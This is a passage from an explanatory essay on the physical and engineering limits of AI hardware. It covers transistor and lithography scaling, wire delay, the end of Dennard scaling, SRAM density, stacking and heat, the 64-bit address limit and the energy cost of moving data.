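where n is the number of sides of the channel that the gate covers and the insulator is silicon dioxide or its equivalent. The gate has to be several times longer than s to stay in control. For a fin 6 nanometres thick, with the gate on three sides and 1 nanometre of insulator, s is 2.4 nanometres. For a sheet 3 nanometres thick with the gate on all four sides, it is 1.5.

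This is why all three manufacturers have replaced fins with thin sheets that the gate surrounds completely. TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* (2026) describes four such sheets stacked in each transistor of an Intel processor. Lammers reports in Semiconductor Digest that Intel has made a laboratory transistor with a 6-nanometre gate and a channel 3 nanometres thick. Transistors with thinner channels worked less well because electrons scattered off the surfaces. Gates half as long as IBM's therefore seem possible, but thinning silicon channels further will not make gates much shorter than that.

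### When a few atoms matter

Manufacturers adjust silicon's electrical behaviour by adding atoms of other elements, called dopants. At a typical concentration of 10¹⁸ dopant atoms per cubic centimetre, a cube of silicon 20 nanometres wide contains eight on average. The atoms land at random, so the number commonly varies by about three either way. A cube 10 nanometres wide contains one on average, and 37 percent of such cubes contain none.

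Some of the billions of transistors on a chip will always be far from the average, and designers have to raise the voltage or leave other safety margins so that these still work. Intel's newest transistors rely less on dopants. The company sets their switching voltage through the materials of the gate, which gives it eight settings without changing the transistors' dimensions.

Thickness is harder to control. A 3-nanometre channel is fewer than six lattice cells thick, so one extra cell makes it 18 percent thicker.

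### The resolution of lithography

The smallest line that a lithography machine can print, measured as half the pitch of a regular pattern, is

k₁ × wavelength / NA.

NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k₁ depends on the lighting, the mask and the light-sensitive material, and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure of such a pattern. The 69-nanometre figure for the industry's 193-nanometre lasers corresponds to a k₁ of 0.5.

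ASML's newer machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. At the minimum k₁ of 0.25, the standard model, with an NA of 0.33, can print lines 10.2 nanometres wide at a pitch of 20.5. The newest model, which costs around $400 million, has an NA of 0.55 and can print lines 6.1 nanometres wide at a pitch of 12.3. Intel prints the densest wires of 18A in a single exposure at a pitch of 32 nanometres. On the standard machine, that takes a k₁ of 0.39, well above the minimum. Manufacturers can also print every second line in one exposure and the lines between them in another, which halves the pitch but adds cost and alignment errors.

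Each photon of extreme ultraviolet light carries 14 times as much energy as one from the older lasers, so the same dose of light contains one-fourteenth as many photons. With so few photons, random variation in where they land makes edges rough and occasionally ruins a feature. Moving to even shorter wavelengths may not help much, because X-rays knock loose electrons that blur the pattern. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry roadmap, expected lithography to reach its limits around 2029, according to Asterisk.

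The gate pitch has stalled for reasons other than lithography, since even the standard machine can print a pitch less than half as large. Each pitch has to fit the gate, an insulating spacer on either side and a metal contact. At a pitch of 48 nanometres, a 12-nanometre gate leaves 36 nanometres for the spacers and contact. Shrinking these further can make the transistor slower, because a narrower contact has more resistance and thinner spacers increase the unwanted capacitance between gate and contact.

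### Wires that get worse as they shrink

A wire's resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-sectional area. Halving both its width and its height therefore quadruples its resistance per millimetre, while its capacitance per millimetre stays about the same. The delay grows with the product of resistance and capacitance, so a signal takes about four times as long to cover a given distance. In very thin copper wires the resistance rises even more, because electrons in copper normally travel about 40 nanometres between collisions, and in a narrower wire they also collide with the sides.

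Designers use thin wires for short connections and thick ones for long distances. According to Markov, chips went from four equal layers of wiring in 2000 to 16 layers, with some wires 32 times thicker than others.

Intel's 18A process moves the wires that supply power to the back of the chip. This leaves more room for signal wires on the front, so Intel could widen the tightest metal pitch from 30 to 32 nanometres and still increase transistor density. Intel attributes an 8 to 10 percent increase in density to the change and reports 24 to 49 percent lower resistance in the vertical connections between layers. Manufacturers can move the power wires only once, though, and the same problem will return if the signal wires have to shrink further.

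### Laboratory transistors below 1 nanometre

Researchers have made transistors with much smaller parts. A team at Tsinghua University built one with a gate length of 0.34 nanometres by using the edge of a sheet of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, as the gate. The channel was molybdenum disulfide, which forms sheets a few atoms thick. Epoch AI lists a transistor from 2020 with a fin 0.6 nanometres wide, and one from 2012 whose active part was a single atom.

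These results show that a transistor can work when one of its parts is the size of an atom, but its other parts are much larger. A gate 0.34 nanometres long saves little space if the contacts beside it are tens of nanometres wide. The single-atom transistor also worked only at temperatures close to absolute zero. Asterisk points out that making one transistor in a laboratory is very different from making hundreds of billions on a chip, and that some materials do not suit mass production. Epoch AI therefore gives such demonstrations little weight in its forecast.

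### Why smaller transistors stopped being faster

Until the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors also made chips faster without making them hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. Suppose engineers divide all dimensions and the supply voltage by k. The capacitance C falls by a factor of k, and the clock frequency f can rise by the same factor. The power of one transistor is proportional to CV²f, so it changes by

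(1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k².

The area of the transistor also falls by k², so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

This pattern, Dennard scaling, ended because the voltage could not keep falling. A lower supply voltage requires transistors with a lower threshold voltage, the voltage at which they switch on. By the 60-millivolt rule, each 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold lets up to ten times as much current leak when the transistor is off. If the voltage stays constant while the clock speeds up, the power per transistor no longer falls and the heat per square millimetre rises by a factor of k² each generation, which is a doubling when k is 1.4. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising the clock frequency. Markov recalls that the industry had expected 10-gigahertz processors at the 45 nm node but got 3 to 4 gigahertz.

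Asterisk instead attributes the stall in clock speeds to gates already being a single molecule wide. This is wrong, since gates are still many atoms long and were several times longer when clock speeds stalled.

In 2014, Markov also warned that heat would soon force designers to keep 99 percent of a chip switched off at any moment. AI processors have avoided this extreme, partly through better cooling. The H100 produces about 0.9 watts of heat per square millimetre, counting its memory. Rubin, with twice the transistor density, produces 1.0 to 1.3, depending on which power figure is right. Power per transistor fell by only 20 to 40 percent while area per transistor halved, so each increase in density makes cooling harder.

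### Why memory shrinks more slowly than logic

Processors keep the data they use most often in static random-access memory (SRAM) on the chip. An SRAM cell usually stores one bit in six transistors. Four form a loop of two circuits that each keep the other from changing state, and the other two give access to the bit. The two circuits have to match closely, because if random variation makes one much stronger than the other, the cell may lose its bit or fail to store a new one. Designers therefore cannot simply use the smallest transistors available. The cell's layout is also already so compact that it gains less than logic does from reducing the height of the rows.

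TSMC's SRAM memory cell measured 0.027 square micrometres at the 7 nm node, according to Jones. It shrank to 0.021 at 5 nm, stayed the same size at 3 nm, and shrank to about 0.0175 at 2 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. Over these three steps, memory cell density rose by a factor of 1.5. The area of a logic column fell from 240 × 57 to 130 × 48 nanometres, a factor of 2.2.

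SRAM and analogue circuits shrink more slowly than logic, which limits how much denser a whole chip can become. TSMC quotes densities for a typical mix of 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analogue circuits. If logic became twice as dense, SRAM gained 20 percent and the analogue part stayed the same, the chip would shrink to 70 percent of its area, making it only 1.4 times as dense. Real chips also tend to miss the advertised figures. SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* (2020) describes a phone processor that fell short of TSMC's claimed density, partly because of this uneven scaling.

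N2 fits about 38 million bits of SRAM into a square millimetre. A chip of the maximum size filled entirely with SRAM would hold 4 gigabytes, compared with the 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory beside a Rubin processor. Most of a large AI model's parameters therefore have to be stored off the processor chip.

### Stacking, larger packages and heat

Manufacturers can also add transistors without shrinking them. Logic circuits use two complementary kinds of transistor, which normally lie side by side. Intel, Samsung and TSMC have demonstrated designs that stack one kind on top of the other. Lammers reports that TSMC has built a working circuit of this type at a gate pitch of 48 nanometres. Stacking could at most double transistor density.

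Flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, is stacked much higher. SemiAnalysis' *Interconnects Beyond Copper* describes a product with 321 layers and Samsung's plans for more than 430. Flash can have so many layers because only a tiny share of its cells is active at any moment, so it produces little heat. The transistors in an AI processor are active much more of the time and so produce more heat.

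A rough calculation shows how quickly heat builds up in stacked logic. Suppose that each layer gives off 1 watt per square millimetre, about as much as Rubin, and that all the heat leaves through the top. Assume also that the wiring and insulation between two layers cause a temperature difference of 10 degrees for every watt per square millimetre that passes through. The lowest gap carries the heat of one layer, the next gap that of two, and so on, so with N layers the bottom is hotter than the top by

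10 × N(N − 1)/2 degrees.

The temperature difference is 10 degrees for two layers, 60 for four and 450 for ten. If each layer gave off a tenth as much heat, the difference across ten layers would be only 45 degrees. The number of logic layers designers can stack therefore depends mostly on how energy-efficient the logic becomes. The 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues consider possible would allow far taller stacks than today's chips do.

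Heat is also a problem for stacked memory. An article in Asterisk explains that warmer cells lose their charge faster and need refreshing more often, which produces more heat. The article predicted that stacking and advanced packaging would raise transistor density at least tenfold by 2030. This now looks much too optimistic, because TSMC plans to increase logic density by little more than 20 percent by 2028. According to an analysis cited by Epoch AI, a 20- to 100-fold improvement is achievable in the long run, depending on whether stacking succeeds.

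Larger packages avoid concentrating heat. Rubin's two pieces of silicon lie next to each other, so doubling the silicon doubled both the heat and the area through which it can escape. A package can grow this way as long as the connections between the pieces are fast enough and the buyer is willing to pay for more silicon.

Cost may stop transistors from shrinking before physics does. Jones discusses reports that TSMC would charge $30,000 for a wafer (a disc of silicon) made with N2, compared with less than $20,000 for one made with its 3 nm process. At 1.5 times the price and 1.15 times the density, each transistor would cost 30 percent more. Jones thinks the real price is lower, but SemiAnalysis found in 2020 that the cost per transistor did not fall between the 7 nm and 5 nm nodes. The most advanced processes also reach AI chips later than phone and laptop chips. According to TechInsights'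 *Intel 18A vs Samsung SF2 vs TSMC N2* (2026), the first 2 nm products are not chips for AI data centres, and Rubin is made with a 3 nm process.

### The 2022 forecast of a ceiling for GPUs

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to calculate when the end of shrinking would stop GPUs from getting faster. From 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they derived the formula

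log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 log₁₀(process size in nm).

Doubling the number of cores, the many small processing units on a GPU, raises the speed by 89 percent. Halving the process size while keeping the number of cores the same raises the speed by 32 percent.

One forecast assumed that process size would follow its past trend until it reached a limit, most likely between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. Designers could then still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores became too small to work well. The median dates were 2030 for the limit on process size and 2033 for the limit on cores. The final speed was between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, excluding the matrix-multiplication units that AI chips rely on.

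The weak point of the forecast is its measure of size. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu knew that process size is "a made-up term", but they used it because it had closely followed the smallest real dimension of transistors in their data. The size of an atom limits only real dimensions, so manufacturers could give a process a name below 0.7 nanometres, as imec's road map does, without breaking any law of physics. The gate pitch could also stop shrinking long before the named sizes do.

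Reaching their ceiling for speed doesn't seem to require much more shrinking. They found that GPUs used for machine learning had at least about 2.4 million transistors per core. At that ratio, Rubin's 336 billion transistors would be enough for 140,000 cores. With that many cores and a process size of 3 nanometres, the formula gives 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is within the predicted final range.

NVIDIA used many of those transistors for matrix units instead. These units let Rubin reach 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16, four times the top of the forecast range, and more than 17 × 10¹⁵ in FP8. The forecast is a poor guide to AI hardware, because designers have gained much of that hardware's speed from specialised circuits and shorter number formats. Rubin's speeds don't refute the forecast, though, because it left out matrix units and concerned longer numbers, and its dates are still ahead. Hobbhahn and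 Besiroglu also left out stacking, and their ceiling applies only to a single GPU.

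## Memory addressing and the 64-bit limit

A processor needs an address for every byte of memory it uses, and most current processors handle addresses as 64-bit numbers. One address space, the set of locations a processor can refer to, therefore has at most 2⁶⁴ bytes, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. That equals 18.4 exabytes, or 16 exbibytes in the binary units that many manuals use. If AGI needed more memory than that, the memory would not all fit in one 64-bit address space.

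### Registers, virtual addresses and physical addresses

A register is a small store inside the processor that holds a number while the processor works on it. A "64-bit processor" is one whose ordinary registers are 64 bits wide. Programs usually keep each address in a single register, so addresses and registers tend to be the same width. RISC-V's *RV64I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1*, part of the manual for an open processor design, sets both at 64 bits. Intel's first x86 processors, however, had 16-bit registers and 20-bit addresses, as Robert Graham of Errata Security (2021) points out in a blog post on 128-bit processors.

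Programs use virtual addresses, and the processor translates each one into a physical address, which identifies a byte in the memory chips. This translation lets every program use the same range of addresses without touching another program's data. According to Intel's manual, it also lets a large virtual address space map onto a smaller physical memory plus disk storage.

Translation works in blocks called pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. The lowest 12 bits of a virtual address give the position within the page and stay the same. The bits above them guide the processor through a series of page tables, which record where each page is. A table has 512 entries, so choosing one takes 9 bits, and the chosen entry leads to the next table. With four levels of tables, a virtual address has

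4 × 9 + 12 = 48 bits,

and with five levels it has 57. A sixth level would bring the total to 66, more than enough to use all 64 bits of a register.

The size of a physical address depends on the page table entries. On Intel and AMD x86 processors, each 64-bit entry uses 40 bits for the page's number and the rest for permissions and other information. Adding the 12 bits for the position within the page gives a 52-bit physical address.

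### Address widths of current processors

Current processors use fewer than 64 bits for either kind of address:

| Processor | Virtual address | Physical address |
|---|---|---|
| x86, four levels of tables | 48 bits (281 TB) | up to 46 bits in 2017 (70 TB) |
| x86, five levels | 57 bits (144 PB) | up to 52 bits (4.5 PB) |
| Arm, basic version | 48 bits (281 TB) | up to 48 bits (281 TB) |
| Arm, with optional extensions | 52 or 56 bits (4.5 or 72 PB) | 52 or 56 bits (4.5 or 72 PB) |
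| NVIDIA Pascal (2016) | 49 bits (563 TB) | 47 bits for system memory (141 TB) |
| NVIDIA Hopper and later | 57 bits (144 PB) | 52 bits (4.5 PB) |

TB stands for terabytes (10¹² bytes) and PB for petabytes (10¹⁵).

The x86 limits have risen several times. Intel's *Protected-Mode Memory Management* allows for 52-bit physical addresses, but the company's first 64-bit chips used only 40 bits, enough for 1.1 terabytes. By 2017 the physical limit was 46 bits, according to *Intel's Next Generation Hardware Virtualization Technologies to Make Cloud more Secure* (Zhang, 2017). These slides attribute the move to a fifth level of page tables to the growth of databases held entirely in memory and to new memory chips that keep their data without power. The change widens virtual addresses to 57 bits (Lenovo Press, 2021), and the Linux kernel documentation's *5-level paging* describes it as a straightforward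 extension of the existing tables.

Arm, whose processor designs many companies use, lists both the 52-bit and the 56-bit versions as optional in *Feature names in A-profile architecture* (2025). Software can lag behind such options. For example, Khandual's proposed Linux change, *Add initial support for FEAT_D128 page tables* (2026), supports Arm's new table format but still caps physical addresses at 52 bits.

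NVIDIA has also widened the virtual addresses in its GPUs. The G80 generation used 40 bits, according to envytools' *Tesla virtual memory*, an unofficial guide, and the Pascal generation raised this to 49, according to NVIDIA's *Pascal MMU Format Changes*. Recent GPUs use 57 bits, according to *Add MMU v3 page table types*, a Linux driver patch based on NVIDIA's documentation. Another version of the patch applies this format to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and all later generations. The format has a 40-bit page number, which combines with a 12-bit position within the page to give a physical address of 52 bits again.

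Designers leave the remaining bits unused because wider addresses would complicate the chip to support memory that nobody can install yet. Macieira (2025), an engineer at Intel, notes that the x86 architecture itself does not fix the limit at 57 bits.

### How the 32-bit limit came to bind

A 32-bit address space ends at 4.3 gigabytes, and users did reach that limit. In a September 1995 newsgroup post from the computer maker Silicon Graphics, *64-bit chips, 32-bit compatibility?*, Mashey (1995) reported that some customers were already pressing for more than 4 gigabytes of memory. By then, manufacturers had sold single-rack machines with 16 gigabytes.

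Intel first widened only the physical addresses. Its Pentium Pro kept 32-bit registers but had 36-bit physical addresses, enough for 69 gigabytes. A program's own addresses were still 32 bits wide, so it could access at most 4.3 gigabytes at a time and had to switch between parts of memory to use more. Databases used this method despite the inconvenience, but according to Graham almost no other software did. Ionescu, in *Behind Windows x64's 44-bit Virtual Memory Addressing Limit*, calls such extensions "patches" rather than real solutions.

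The lasting solution was wider registers and addresses. The first 64-bit MIPS processor, the R4000, appeared in 1990, five years before Mashey's post, and by January 1996 some 64-bit microprocessors cost less than $35, according to Mashey. The change reached ordinary computers much later. AMD announced a 64-bit extension of x86 in 1999 and sold the first processor with it in April 2003, according to Wikipedia's *X86-64*. Graham says Intel's average desktop processor reached 64 bits in 2010, 20 years after the R4000.

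The 4-gigabyte limit was binding for certain programs. Removing it everywhere took two decades, mostly because few people needed more memory and those who did could buy a 64-bit machine. The limit also applied only to one program on one machine. A job that could be divided among a hundred 32-bit computers with 4 gigabytes each could use all 400 gigabytes.

Software can impose a lower address limit than the processor does, as Windows did on early 64-bit processors. Windows kept certain lists whose first entry combined an address with two counters, and it had to update all three in one indivisible step. The first 64-bit x86 chips could do this for only 8 bytes. The counters left 39 bits for the address. Microsoft's programmers gained four more by placing list entries only at multiples of 16 bytes, so that the last four bits were always zero, and another because the top bit could be inferred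 from context. This limited addresses to 44 bits, or 17.6 terabytes, a sixteenth of what the processor allowed. According to Ionescu, Microsoft had already written a 16-byte version of the list that would remove the restriction on newer chips.

### Filling a 64-bit address space

A model takes up much more memory during training than afterward. A common training method stores 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (which indicates how to adjust it), 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages. 2⁶⁴ bytes could hold this data for 2⁶⁰ parameters (1.2 × 10¹⁸), about 400,000 times as many as Kimi K3 has. For a model as large as Kimi K3, the data would take up 45 terabytes, which requires 46 address bits.

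Training such a gigantic model would be a far bigger problem than addressing it. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token, a word or part of a word, in the training text. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so for N parameters the training compute is

6 × N × 20N = 120N².

With N at 1.2 × 10¹⁸, this comes to 1.6 × 10³⁸ FLOP, about 300 billion times the largest published estimates for an actual training run, which are around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. CMOS chips at the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimated would need about 1,600 years to do this computation, even if they used as much energy each year as the whole world did in 2021.

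Many models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute. Even if this saved a factor of a thousand, the run would still use more energy than the world consumes in a year. AGI may also need far less memory than this. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and one byte for each would fit into 50 address bits.

The hardware would be less far-fetched than the training run, though still enormous. Filling 2⁶⁴ bytes would take 64 million Rubin GPUs, at 288 gigabytes each. They would fill 1,600 of NVIDIA's 100-megawatt sites and draw 160 gigawatts. At $3.57 an hour per GPU, they would cost about $2 trillion a year.

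No single processor could make much use of so much memory. Reading all of it once would take 27 days at 8 terabytes per second, the memory speed of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and about 10 days at Rubin's 22 terabytes per second. If all 64 million Rubins read their own memory at the same time, they would need only 13 milliseconds, but each would read just 288 gigabytes, which 39 address bits can cover.

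A very large AI system could nevertheless have more than 2⁶⁴ bytes of memory in total. The hypothetical system that performs 10²⁴ FLOP/s in FP16 would take 250 million Rubins running at peak speed. Together they would have 7.2 × 10¹⁹ bytes of memory, almost four times 2⁶⁴, so a single address space that gave every byte its own address would need 66 bits.

### Why a cluster can do without a single address space

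Large AI systems don't have to work that way. Each processor in a cluster, or each small group of processors, has its own address space, so the same address can refer to a different memory location in each. When one processor needs data from another, the sender puts the data in a message that identifies the receiver. The receiving machine stores the data at an address in its own memory.

When a cluster trains a model, each GPU holds a share of the parameters or training data and does its part of the calculation. The GPUs then exchange results, such as gradients, and add them up. A program on one GPU refers to data on another by that GPU's number and a position in its memory, so it never needs a single address that covers the whole cluster. Together, the two numbers work like a longer address. Numbering 250 million GPUs takes 28 bits, so combined with 64-bit local addresses they could distinguish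 2⁹² bytes.

Existing machines already run with more total memory than any one of their processors could address. Frontier, an American supercomputer from 2022, has 9.2 petabytes, according to *128-bit Addresses for the Masses (of Memory and Devices)* by Bacou, Chader and colleagues. A 52-bit physical address, the widest in x86, covers less than half of that. NVIDIA's planned site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs would have 11.5 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory, two and a half times what each GPU's 52-bit addresses can cover.

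Passing messages makes programming harder, because programmers have to decide where to keep the data and when to send it. It also takes time, but so does fetching data from a distant memory through a shared address space, since the signal has to travel just as far.

### Shared memory in AI systems

Some AI systems let processors reach one another's memory directly. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack links 72 Rubin GPUs this way. Their high-bandwidth memory adds up to 20.7 terabytes, which takes 45 bits to address. The rack's 36 central processors add another 54 terabytes of slower memory, and addressing the total of about 75 terabytes takes 47 bits.

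Google's Ironwood systems are larger, with up to 9,216 chips of 192 gigabytes each. That makes 1.77 petabytes in total, which takes 51 bits to address. Google describes this memory as shared, but a chip normally copies data from neighbouring chips' memory before working on it, so the system is somewhere between a shared-memory machine and a cluster that passes messages. Either way, a 64-bit address space is large enough for 10,000 such systems.

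Shared-memory systems can use more addresses than they have bytes of memory. Mashey explained that the simplest design uses the top bits of an address to select one of several memories and the remaining bits to select a byte within it. Every memory then gets a range whose size is a power of two, and any addresses it doesn't fill are wasted. Each Ironwood chip's 192 gigabytes would get a range of 275 gigabytes, or 38 bits. Selecting one of 9,216 chips takes 14 more, so the system would need 52 bits instead of 51. A Rubin's 288 gigabytes would need a range of 39 bits, so a 64-bit space would have room for only 34 million Rubins instead of 64 million. The waste uses about one extra bit, which matters little when a 64-bit address has about a dozen to spare.

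### The case for 128 bits

Some computer designers think that 64 bits will eventually be too few. RISC-V's *RV128I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 1.7* describes a variant with 128-bit registers and addresses. It opens with Gordon Bell and William Strecker's 1976 warning that the one design mistake that is hard to recover from is "not having enough address bits for memory addressing and memory management". The manual says it is unclear when anyone will need a single address space of more than 64 bits.

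In a 2023 workshop paper, Bacou and colleagues argue for starting early on the move beyond 64-bit addresses. They expect computers to increasingly treat disks and other storage as if they were memory, with an address for every byte. Frontier's 716 petabytes of storage would then already need 60-bit addresses. If designers wait too long, they may fall back on makeshift extensions like the one in the Pentium Pro. RISC-V's designers also want to avoid such extensions because they cause trouble for operating systems.

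Datasets can grow beyond 2⁶⁴ bytes. The training text for the model with 1.2 × 10¹⁸ parameters, for example, would have 2.3 × 10¹⁹ tokens, which exceeds the limit even at one byte per token. But a program can find data on a disk by file name and position within the file, and it needs memory addresses only for the part it is currently using. A single address space for all the data would be more convenient, but it isn't necessary.

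The top bits of an address also have other uses. On some Arm (2026) processors, four of the 64 bits can hold a tag. The processor compares it with a tag attached to the memory, and a mismatch shows that a program has used an address it should not have. Some programs store their own information in the top bits, which causes trouble when newer processors use those bits for addressing. Linux therefore gives the longer addresses of newer x86 chips only to programs that request them. If tags take up 8 bits, the remaining 56 can address 72 petabytes, the memory of 250,000 Rubins. This is far less than 2⁶⁴ bytes but still 40 times the memory of Google's largest Ironwood system, and the tags are optional.

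Forecasts of when 64 bits will run out depend heavily on the starting point and the assumed rate of growth. Mashey noted in 1995 that memory chips quadrupled in capacity every three years, using up two address bits each time. At that rate, the 32 bits added by the move to 64 would last 48 years, until 2043. He thought programs might use up virtual addresses sooner, around 2020, because they can reserve far more addresses than the machine has memory. That date has passed without a general move to 128 bits.

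Graham started from the largest server that Amazon rented out in 2020, which had 24 terabytes of memory and so needed 45-bit addresses. If addresses grew by one bit every two years, the remaining 19 bits would last until 2058. He also considered that people might begin to call for 128-bit registers within 12 years, because some machines already needed 50 bits to address their storage and tags often reduce the usable width to 56 bits. But he thought the change might never come, because the few programs that need so much data can leave the problem to specialised software.

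Actual growth has been slower than either assumed. From the 16-gigabyte machines of 1995 to Amazon's 24-terabyte server, memory doubled about every 2.4 years, and at that pace servers would reach 2⁶⁴ bytes around 2066. Shared AI systems are closer to the limit. Ironwood, introduced in 2025, is only about 13 doublings away. At one doubling every two years, such systems would reach the limit around 2052. If their memory grew 2.5-fold a year, as the performance of leading AI supercomputers has done, they would reach it in about 2035. The earlier date seems unlikely, because it would require a single shared system with as much memory as tens of millions of today's GPUs. But it is close enough that designers of shared-memory systems have some reason to consider the limit now.

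### What wider addresses would cost

Bacou and colleagues expect that doubling the width of everything in a processor would take significantly more power and chip area and make the processor slower, though they did not measure these effects. Addresses stored in memory would also take up twice as much space. When the industry moved from 32 to 64 bits, transistors were shrinking so fast that the extra circuits soon stopped mattering, but the same can't be expected now.

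The arithmetic also becomes slightly slower. When a processor adds two numbers, a carry from the lowest digit can affect the highest. Fast adders combine the carries in pairs, then in groups of four and so on, which takes about six stages for 64 bits and seven for 128. Graham notes that many processors already have registers of 128 to 512 bits, but they treat each register as a row of shorter numbers, with no carry from one to the next.

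Khandual's patch for Arm uses 128-bit page table entries. A table of 4,096 bytes then holds 256 entries instead of 512, so each level handles 8 bits of the address instead of 9. Covering a 48-bit virtual address takes five levels instead of four, so the processor may have to make one more memory access when it looks up a page it has not used recently.

To limit such overhead, Bacou and colleagues propose a processor with a 64-bit part for ordinary calculations and a 128-bit part for addresses. Since many addresses share the same top bits, the chip could store those bits once and refer to them by a short code. The group has also begun to adapt programming tools to 128-bit RISC-V and reports that they already work for simple software.

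Wider addresses would probably add less overhead to AI than to most other uses of computers. A model's parameters are numbers in long arrays, and the processor finds each one by adding its position to the address where the array starts. Kimi K3's trillions of parameters therefore don't need trillions of stored addresses. Page tables would also stay small. If a Rubin GPU used 2-megabyte pages, which NVIDIA's GPUs have supported since Pascal, the lowest level of its page tables would need about 137,000 entries. Even at 16 bytes each, these entries would take up only 2.2 megabytes of the GPU's 288 gigabytes of memory.

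### Where physics limits memory

The 64-bit limit is a convention based on the width of registers, which designers have changed before. It does not limit the memory available for AGI, because a cluster can use more than 2⁶⁴ bytes without any change to its processors, and designers could widen addresses if a single larger address space ever proved worthwhile.

Physical limits allow far more memory than 64 bits can address. Ignatchenko (2012), in *2^256 Bytes of Memory is More than Anyone Would Ever Get*, calculated how much silicon a memory would need if each bit took up one atom. A cubic centimetre of silicon has about 5 × 10²² atoms, so 2⁶⁴ bytes would fit into 3 cubic millimetres. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each of its 10²⁵ nuclei, would need about 80 address bits.

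By contrast, Ignatchenko found that a full 128-bit address space would take 54 cubic kilometres of silicon. A 256-bit space would take about 10⁷⁸ atoms, or between 1 and 10 percent of those in the observable universe. Somewhere between 64 and 128 bits, then, the address space exceeds the memory that anyone could realistically build from the available matter.

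## Moving data between memory and processors

A memory a thousand times larger needs addresses only ten bits longer, but most of its bytes are further from the processor, so fetching them takes more time and energy. Dettmers uses this in his case against AGI.

### How access time grows with memory size

Light travels 16 centimetres in one tick of the H100's 1.83-gigahertz clock, as Ho and colleagues note. A request has to reach the memory and the data has to come back, so data more than 8 centimetres away cannot arrive within one tick. Electrical signals on a chip are slower than light, so the actual limit is shorter.

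Suppose a processor is at the centre of a flat, round memory with σ bits per unit of area. If the memory holds N bits and has radius r, then N = πr²σ. A signal of speed v makes the round trip to the edge in

t = 2r/v = (2/v) × √(N/πσ).

If the memory fills a ball with ρ bits per unit of volume, then N = (4/3)πr³ρ and

t = (2/v) × ∛(3N/4πρ).

With 100 times as much memory, the round trip takes 10 times as long in the plane and 4.6 times as long in the ball.

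The shape of a very large memory strongly affects how quickly it can be accessed. At the density of TSMC's N2 process, 2⁶⁴ bytes of SRAM would cover a disc with a radius of 1.1 kilometres, and light would take 7.4 microseconds to travel from the centre to the edge and back. Stacked in layers 0.05 millimetres apart, the same memory would fit into a ball with a radius of 3.6 metres, and the round trip would take 24 nanoseconds. The ball would be much harder to cool, because a ball's volume grows faster than its surface area.

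*Memory access is O(N^[1/3])* (2025) argues that the cube root models real computers better, but the access times it uses as evidence came from a chatbot. According to the description of a memory benchmark on Ecosyste.ms, the square root is the limit even in three dimensions, because the information inside a sphere can grow only with the square of its radius. That follows from the Bekenstein bound if the memory is so massive that it is about to become a black hole, but it doesn't apply to memory made of silicon.

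Caches, the fast SRAM memories on the processor chip, can be used to test both formulas. The delays below come from Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, and the sizes are typical for each kind of memory. The last three columns compare each delay with that of the smallest cache.

| Memory | Assumed size | Delay | Measured ratio | Square root | Cube root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 cache | 32 KB | 0.5 ns | 1 | 1 | 1 |
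| Level 2 cache | 512 KB | 2.8 ns | 5.6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Level 3 cache | 32 MB | 28 ns | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| Main memory | 32 GB | about 126 ns | about 250 | 1,000 | 100 |

Neither formula fits well, because the caches are slower than both predict and main memory falls between the two predictions. West Chester University's *Memory hierarchy and cache memories* gives 4 clock ticks for level 1, 10 for level 2 and 50 to 200 for main memory. Its level 2 figure is closer to the cube root, and its main memory figure is faster than either formula predicts. The benchmark's own measurements follow the square root, but its author doubts that the physical limit is the reason.

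The speed of light seems to account for little of the delay in fetching data from main memory. Light could travel 38 metres during a 126-nanosecond memory access, but a computer's main memory is only centimetres from the processor. Most of the delay comes from the memory's circuits, which manufacturers design for capacity and low cost rather than speed. The speed of light becomes important when a memory, or a group of processors, fills a building.

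Caches hide much of the delay, but only if programs use the same data repeatedly. If a cache takes one tick to respond and a miss adds another 100, a program that finds its data in the cache 97 percent of the time waits 4 ticks on average, compared with 2 ticks at 99 percent.

### How much energy a bit takes to move

Ho and colleagues collected estimates of the energy a chip uses for different tasks. A femtojoule (fJ) is 10⁻¹⁵ joules, and a picojoule is 1,000 fJ.

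| Task | Energy |
|---|---|
| Storing a bit in DRAM | 10 fJ |
| One FP16 operation | about 150 fJ |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 600 fJ |
| Reading a bit from DRAM | about 5,000 fJ |
| Sending a bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 fJ |

Reading a bit takes 500 times as much energy as storing it, mostly because the computer has to charge long wires. Fetching a 16-bit weight (a model parameter) from DRAM takes 80 picojoules, about as much energy as 530 FP16 operations. Even sending it across the chip takes as much energy as 64 of those operations.

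A model uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition per token. Fetching the weight from memory uses about as much energy as doing this arithmetic for 270 tokens. If the chip fetches the weight again for every token, more than 99 percent of the combined energy goes into moving data.

The DRAM figure comes from publications from 2011 and 2014, so it predates the memory in current AI chips. At 5 picojoules per bit, Rubin's memory would use 880 watts at its full 22 terabytes per second, between 38 and 49 percent of the chip's rated power. Rubin's actual energy per bit is probably lower, since the chip also needs power for arithmetic. But even at 2.5 picojoules per bit, a weight would have to serve more than 100 tokens to break even.

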